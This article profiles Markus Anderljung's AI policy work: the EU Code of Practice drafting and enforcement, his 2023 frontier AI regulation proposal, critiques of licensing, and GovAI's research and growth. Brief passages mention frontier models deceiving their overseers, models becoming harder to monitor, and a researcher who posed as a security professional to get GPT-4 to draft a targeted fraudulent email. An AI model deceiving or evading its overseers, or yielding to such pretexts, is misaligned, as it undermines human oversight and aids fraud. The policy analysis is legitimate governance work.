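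According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission's AI Office invited interested parties to take part in the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants joined an opening meeting on 30 September 2024. They included AI companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. The AI Office divided them into four working groups and appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. The experts wrote a draft, participants commented in meetings or in writing within two weeks, and the experts revised it. AI companies also had separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, so the firms that would have to follow the code had more access than other participants.

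One working group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk. Communia's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) describes the subject of Working Group 4 as "governance risk mitigation", meaning how companies should organise themselves and answer for the risks they create. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anderljung and Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, as the group's two vice-chairs. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group.

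The EU appointment gave him the most direct influence on policy of the four. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the chairs and vice-chairs of the three risk groups say the Commission appointed them "to lead the drafting" of the code's Safety and Security chapter. They had to take account of what the participants wanted, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, judged whether the finished code was adequate. Nine people share responsibility for the chapter, and no source attributes a particular passage to Anderljung.

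The Commission expected a final version of the code from May 2025 but published it on 10 July. The drafting is over, so Anderljung is now a former vice-chair, although the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and GovAI both still describe him as "currently serving" as a vice-chair drafting the code.

### What the chapter asks of companies

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must write a framework explaining how they will assess and limit severe risks, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and test each model against that level. They must also protect their models from theft.

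The three risk groups produced a single chapter, but several of its commitments clearly concern governance, which Working Group 4 handled. A company gives the AI Office a report on each model, with a risk assessment and an explanation of why releasing the model is acceptable. It decides which managers and staff are responsible for systemic risk and gives them the resources they need. It must not retaliate against workers who take concerns to the authorities. It tracks serious incidents and reports them by fixed deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

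These commitments leave most of the judgement with the company, which assesses its own model against a limit it has chosen and then has to defend the result to the AI Office. This lets the code keep up with a fast-changing technology, but the arrangement works only if companies report honestly and the AI Office has enough expertise to notice when they do not.

### Signatures and enforcement

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Meta had already refused. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which Anderljung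 had worked on.

By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, plus xAI. The Commission does not explain why that is fewer than the 26 first reported, but the best-known companies all remain on the list, as does Anthropic. Several of the largest signatories are American, so the code has some influence on companies based outside Europe. This is not yet a de facto Brussels effect, which would require those companies to change what they do for customers outside Europe too.

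Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The AI Office could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, the European Commission set enforcement to start in August 2027.

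The AI Office has used its new powers quickly but, as far as is publicly known, only to request information. According to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, had found the office "very cooperative" until then.

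*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had recently, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions are close to the subject of Working Group 4 and are an early test of whether the Commission can get full answers from companies that have signed the code.

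The same month, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about, for instance, computing power and test results.

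## Leading policy and research at GovAI

Anderljung was GovAI's head of policy when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2023. He described his job as working out what powerful institutions should do about AI systems far more advanced than those of the time. He mainly meant the American, British and EU governments and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Part of the work was broad analysis of which actions made sense. The rest was detailed advice for people who already had a plan: "you're planning on doing X? Maybe you should do X Prime".

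Anderljung thought the field was moving towards detailed advice because governments and companies had begun to act. The problem had also become more concrete. If the most capable systems need enormous amounts of computing power, only a handful of companies can build them, and a government knows whom to regulate. He said he would happily give up an hour two years earlier to have another hour now. When asked what governments should do most urgently, he said they should properly regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. He had just published a paper on regulating it.

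### A proposal for regulating frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) dealt with foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. It defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or deceiving the people meant to control them. The definition included models that only might have such abilities, because many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone knew what a new model could do. It excluded narrow systems, even dangerous ones such as a program that designs toxic molecules, because more targeted laws could deal with those. Anderljung and his colleagues did not think any model then in use was dangerous enough to meet the definition.

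The paper lists 24 authors, although Anderljung spoke of 26 in the interview. Eight gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere For AI, and the others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Some wrote the text, while others sent detailed comments or attended a workshop on a draft, and nobody had to endorse every claim. Anderljung comes first partly because the six main contributors appear in alphabetical order, but he clearly helped to lead the project. He was one of two corresponding authors, and the paper credits only him and two OpenAI employees, Cullen O'Keefe and Anderljung's former GovAI colleague Jade Leung, with a major part in the writing and research.

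The group identified three problems that make frontier models hard to regulate, the first of which it called "unexpected capabilities". Developers can predict fairly well that a bigger model will get better at guessing the next piece of text, but not which skills it will pick up. Anderljung's example was multiplying three-digit numbers, which models did very badly until, at a certain size, they quite suddenly managed it. Users also discover abilities after a model's release. For example, it took people a while to notice that models answer many questions better when told to reason step by step.

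The next problem, "deployment safety", is that a developer who knows about a dangerous ability may still be unable to stop people from using it. Anderljung's colleague Julian Hazell presented himself as a cybersecurity researcher and got GPT-4 to suggest a fraudulent email aimed at a particular politician. A real researcher might have a good reason to ask for this, and the model can't easily tell the difference.

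The last problem is proliferation. Others may copy or steal a model, or its developer may publish it for anyone to download. Anderljung guessed in 2023 that downloadable models were about two years behind the best ones.

He was most worried about the three problems occurring together. A company could train a model, add safeguards and release it for download before anyone discovered that it had a dangerous ability, and the company could not then take the model back. Rules that apply only when someone uses AI for a particular purpose would come too late. He therefore wanted regulation to begin while companies were still developing their models, and he later urged the British government to take this approach.

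The proposed system had three parts:

- **Standards:** experts from inside and outside the industry would agree on good practice and keep it up to date. At a minimum, developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, base the decision to release it on the results, and watch for new dangers afterwards.
- **Visibility:** companies would have to tell regulators about the frontier models they were developing, and the law would protect whistleblowers.
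- **Enforcement:** a government body would punish companies that broke the rules, or companies would need a licence.

Anderljung preferred licences and admitted that some of his co-authors were less sure. He favoured requiring a company to have one licence to develop frontier models and another for each model it released. He was less certain about requiring a licence for each training run. Licensing would be unusual for software but, as he pointed out, it is normal for aircraft, medicines and power stations. The workload would also have been manageable, since by his count companies released fewer than a dozen such systems a year.

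A regulator would need to identify frontier models before they were built. The group suggested doing this mainly by compute, and Anderljung cited a threshold of at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, more than most systems of the time had used. The group conceded that its definition was not yet precise enough for a law, and that better data or algorithms could produce a dangerous model with less compute.

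A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as computing gets cheaper, because more people can afford to build a model of any given ability. Anderljung accepted this, but he thought licences would keep a gap between the tightly controlled best models and the older ones anyone could use, giving society time to prepare. Society might use a future GPT-7 to defend itself against people misusing GPT-4. This is plausible for cyberattacks but much less reassuring for biological weapons, where, as he said, what matters is whether someone can make the weapon at all, however good other people's models are.

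### The danger of entrenching large companies

The group had thanked Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, an AI research and teaching organisation, for his comments on the paper, but he was not persuaded. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or make matters worse by "concentrating power in unsustainable ways". He thought it might undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment. In his view, governments had to strike a balance between defending society and letting it defend itself, and he wanted more openness and wider consultation before they chose.

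80,000 Hours asked Anderljung about a related danger, regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He said regulators need people who understand the industry, and most of those people work in it. Large companies can then push for requirements that are easy for them to meet and hard for their competitors. He called these "real concerns" but not "knock-down arguments". He said governments could make people wait before moving between a regulator and the industry, in either direction. They could also bring outsiders into an open rule-making process, so that a company pursuing its own interests would be easy to spot.

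He added that critics need to show that the industry has skewed the rules in its favour so much that society would be better off without them, not just that the rules keep competitors out. He thought such cases were rare. His example was the American boards that set electricity prices. People from the industry came to fill some of these boards, and other people noticed and reformed them. But he said he did not know this history well, so the example is weak evidence for a general claim.

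He also considered giving enforcement to several existing regulators, which are harder to capture than a single one, and letting people who are harmed sue the developer. He thought such lawsuits had an important role but would not be nearly enough.

His remedies are sensible protection against a regulator that serves the industry. They do not fully answer Howard, because even an honest regulator would leave the best models with a few licensed companies, and Anderljung's plan depended on that gap in access. Their underlying disagreement is about whether wide access to AI helps defenders or attackers more. The answer probably varies, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that AI might help cyber defenders more than attackers if defenders fixed weaknesses quickly enough.

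Critics also had some reason to be suspicious of the group, since a third of its members had ties to companies that the rules would cover. Leung later moved from OpenAI into the British government, where she became the prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). Her move was not a case of regulatory capture, since the institute does not regulate companies, but it shows how few experts there are and why a strict waiting period would make it harder for the government to hire them.

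### Regulating too early

Anderljung himself also worried that governments might write poor standards into law while researchers still understood little about how these models worked, and then find the standards hard to change. He was most afraid of standards that made sense in 2023 but were too weak for later risks. Nobody yet had a settled list of tests for dangerous abilities, so a law could only tell companies to do their best, and a careless company could get away with bad tests.

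He said he would introduce such a system immediately if he could. If he were guaranteed the system either then or a year later, he would perhaps wait, though he added, "I'm not confident". This was a modest position for the lead author of a regulatory proposal, and it was reasonable because a year's delay would allow better tests but also leave another generation of models without oversight.

He took up the problem again in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which he wrote with Jonas Schuett and three other GovAI colleagues. A government can set a general principle, such as that AI systems be safe and secure, or it can prescribe exactly how to test them. General principles adapt to new technology but leave companies a lot of freedom, while detailed rules are easier to check but go out of date. Anderljung and his coauthors argue that there is a spectrum between the two, and that regulators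 should decide how specific to make each requirement and adjust it as they learn more. He later recommended that Britain set up a regulator that works this way.

Several governments have since adopted parts of the 2023 proposal. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure Anderljung had cited, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024 with a lower threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses the 10²⁶ threshold and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and New York has passed its own law. All of these measures give regulators some visibility, but none requires a licence.

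The similarities don't prove that lawmakers got these ideas from the paper, since many people were proposing such rules in 2023. However, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), expert witnesses cited the paper in testimony to both houses of the US Congress, and the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety also cited it.

### From head of policy to director

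In May 2024 GovAI still listed Anderljung as "Head of Policy; Senior Research Fellow". GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that the organisation had expanded his responsibilities and made him Director of Policy and Research, so the change came between May and December 2024. Earlier profiles give the older title, and some organisations have never updated theirs.

With the new title, Anderljung became responsible for research across the organisation, not just for the policy team. GovAI broke up that team at about the same time and began to organise its researchers by subject. In May 2024, the listed duties of Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, included "overseeing its research", but the next report left this out, presumably because Anderljung had taken it over. Anderljung also sits on the three-person board of GovAI's British subsidiary.

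The research team he directs grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). GovAI also set up a risk management team under Schuett, who now uses the surname Freund, and a team that studies how people might use AI to cause serious harm. Some of the work continues the detailed advice that Anderljung described in 2023. For instance, GovAI's researchers comment on AI companies' safety frameworks, documents that the EU code of practice also calls for.

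### Recent research

His position in author lists has changed with his job. In 2023 he was first author of several papers, including the one on frontier regulation. In 2025 he co-wrote five of the 28 publications on GovAI's list and was first author only on the British history, where he shared that position. He is now often listed last or near the end, where many fields put the senior researcher who supervised the work. This fits his role as a research director, but it makes his own contribution harder to identify.

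Much of the newer work addresses problems the 2023 proposal left open. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), on which he is the last of five authors, develops his earlier point that licences only buy time. It starts from the premise that as costs fall and more developers can build advanced systems, limiting who has them gets harder and blocks more good uses. According to GovAI's summary, the paper offers a way to look for measures that help society avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them or repair the damage, and applies it to election interference, cyberterrorism and loss of control over AI.

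*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) is about the pressure AI companies put on each other. Anderljung is the fourth of its five authors, after Sophie Williams, Noemi Dreksler and Aidan Homewood. They analysed companies' published policies and looked at "marginal risk", the risk a new model adds to some baseline. The baseline may be the models that competitors have already released, since a model that can do nothing new adds little danger. GovAI reports that the team found problems with policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because of a competitor's release. If one company releases a poorly protected model, the next can argue that its own makes little difference, and so can the one after that, while the total risk keeps rising. In 2023 Anderljung had described regulation as a way to put a floor under safe behaviour, which would stop this kind of race.

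*Frontier AI Auditing*, which he also co-wrote, proposes how audits of AI developers should work but does not test them. His GovAI profile quotes the paper's definition of auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, together with outside evaluation. The proposal follows from a call for outside scrutiny that Anderljung and his co-authors made in 2023. That year, he told 80,000 Hours that about 50 outside testers had worked on GPT-4 for six months, and that he expected this to be "woefully inadequate" for more capable systems.

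In a 2023 GovAI survey, Anderljung and his colleagues asked 51 leading experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible safety practices, and found very high agreement on many of them. That is encouraging for auditors, but agreeing with a practice in a survey is much easier for a company than opening its records.

Other recent papers go beyond rules for developers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), led by Alan Chan with Anderljung as the last of eight authors, deals with AI systems that act for people, for example by making phone calls or buying goods online. Even if such an agent is well behaved, a shop still needs to know whom to hold responsible if a user orders the agent to break the law. The paper therefore proposes shared technical systems outside the agents, similar to the common security protocols that websites rely on. These would link agents to their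 users, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and repair harm. Like most of Anderljung's recent work, the paper is a conceptual argument, so its value depends on whether anyone builds the systems.

He also co-wrote *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper on how to track the share of AI research that AI performs. It starts from the premise that the extent and eventual effects of this automation are still uncertain. GovAI made the subject one of its new research areas for 2026.

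### His present post and the expansion in Washington

The 2025 annual report, written at the start of 2026, is the latest dated document that lists Anderljung as Director of Policy and Research. His undated profile on GovAI's website gives the same title. The profile includes the papers on auditing and research automation, which are missing from GovAI's list for 2025, so it was updated after the annual report, although its line on the EU code of practice is out of date. He most likely still held the post in late 2026.

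GovAI has grown quickly during his time there. It had 25 staff in May 2024 and 40 full-time staff, including visiting researchers, at the end of 2025. Its spending rose from $3.9 million in 2023 to $11.9 million in 2025. The fellowship he once ran drew about 250 applicants in 2019 and 18,000 in 2025. GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to London in April 2025, and it planned to expand the research team by another 25–50% in 2026.

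Much of GovAI's growth is now in the United States. In 2024 it hoped to hire one or two policy researchers in Washington, and it later admitted that it had spent comparatively little time on American policymakers that year. On 13 November 2026, GovAI announced a permanent Washington office and said it hoped to grow its US policy research team from five people to dozens over the coming years. The announcement does not mention Anderljung, but he would presumably oversee the team.

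GovAI hosted 13 fellows in Washington in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026. It also runs a part-time course for people who work on policy in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks, with a fourth group due to finish in December 2026. Its recent American research covers AI's effect on jobs, the cost of data centres, the obstacles to using AI in the US military and the danger of AI-assisted attacks on the power grid.
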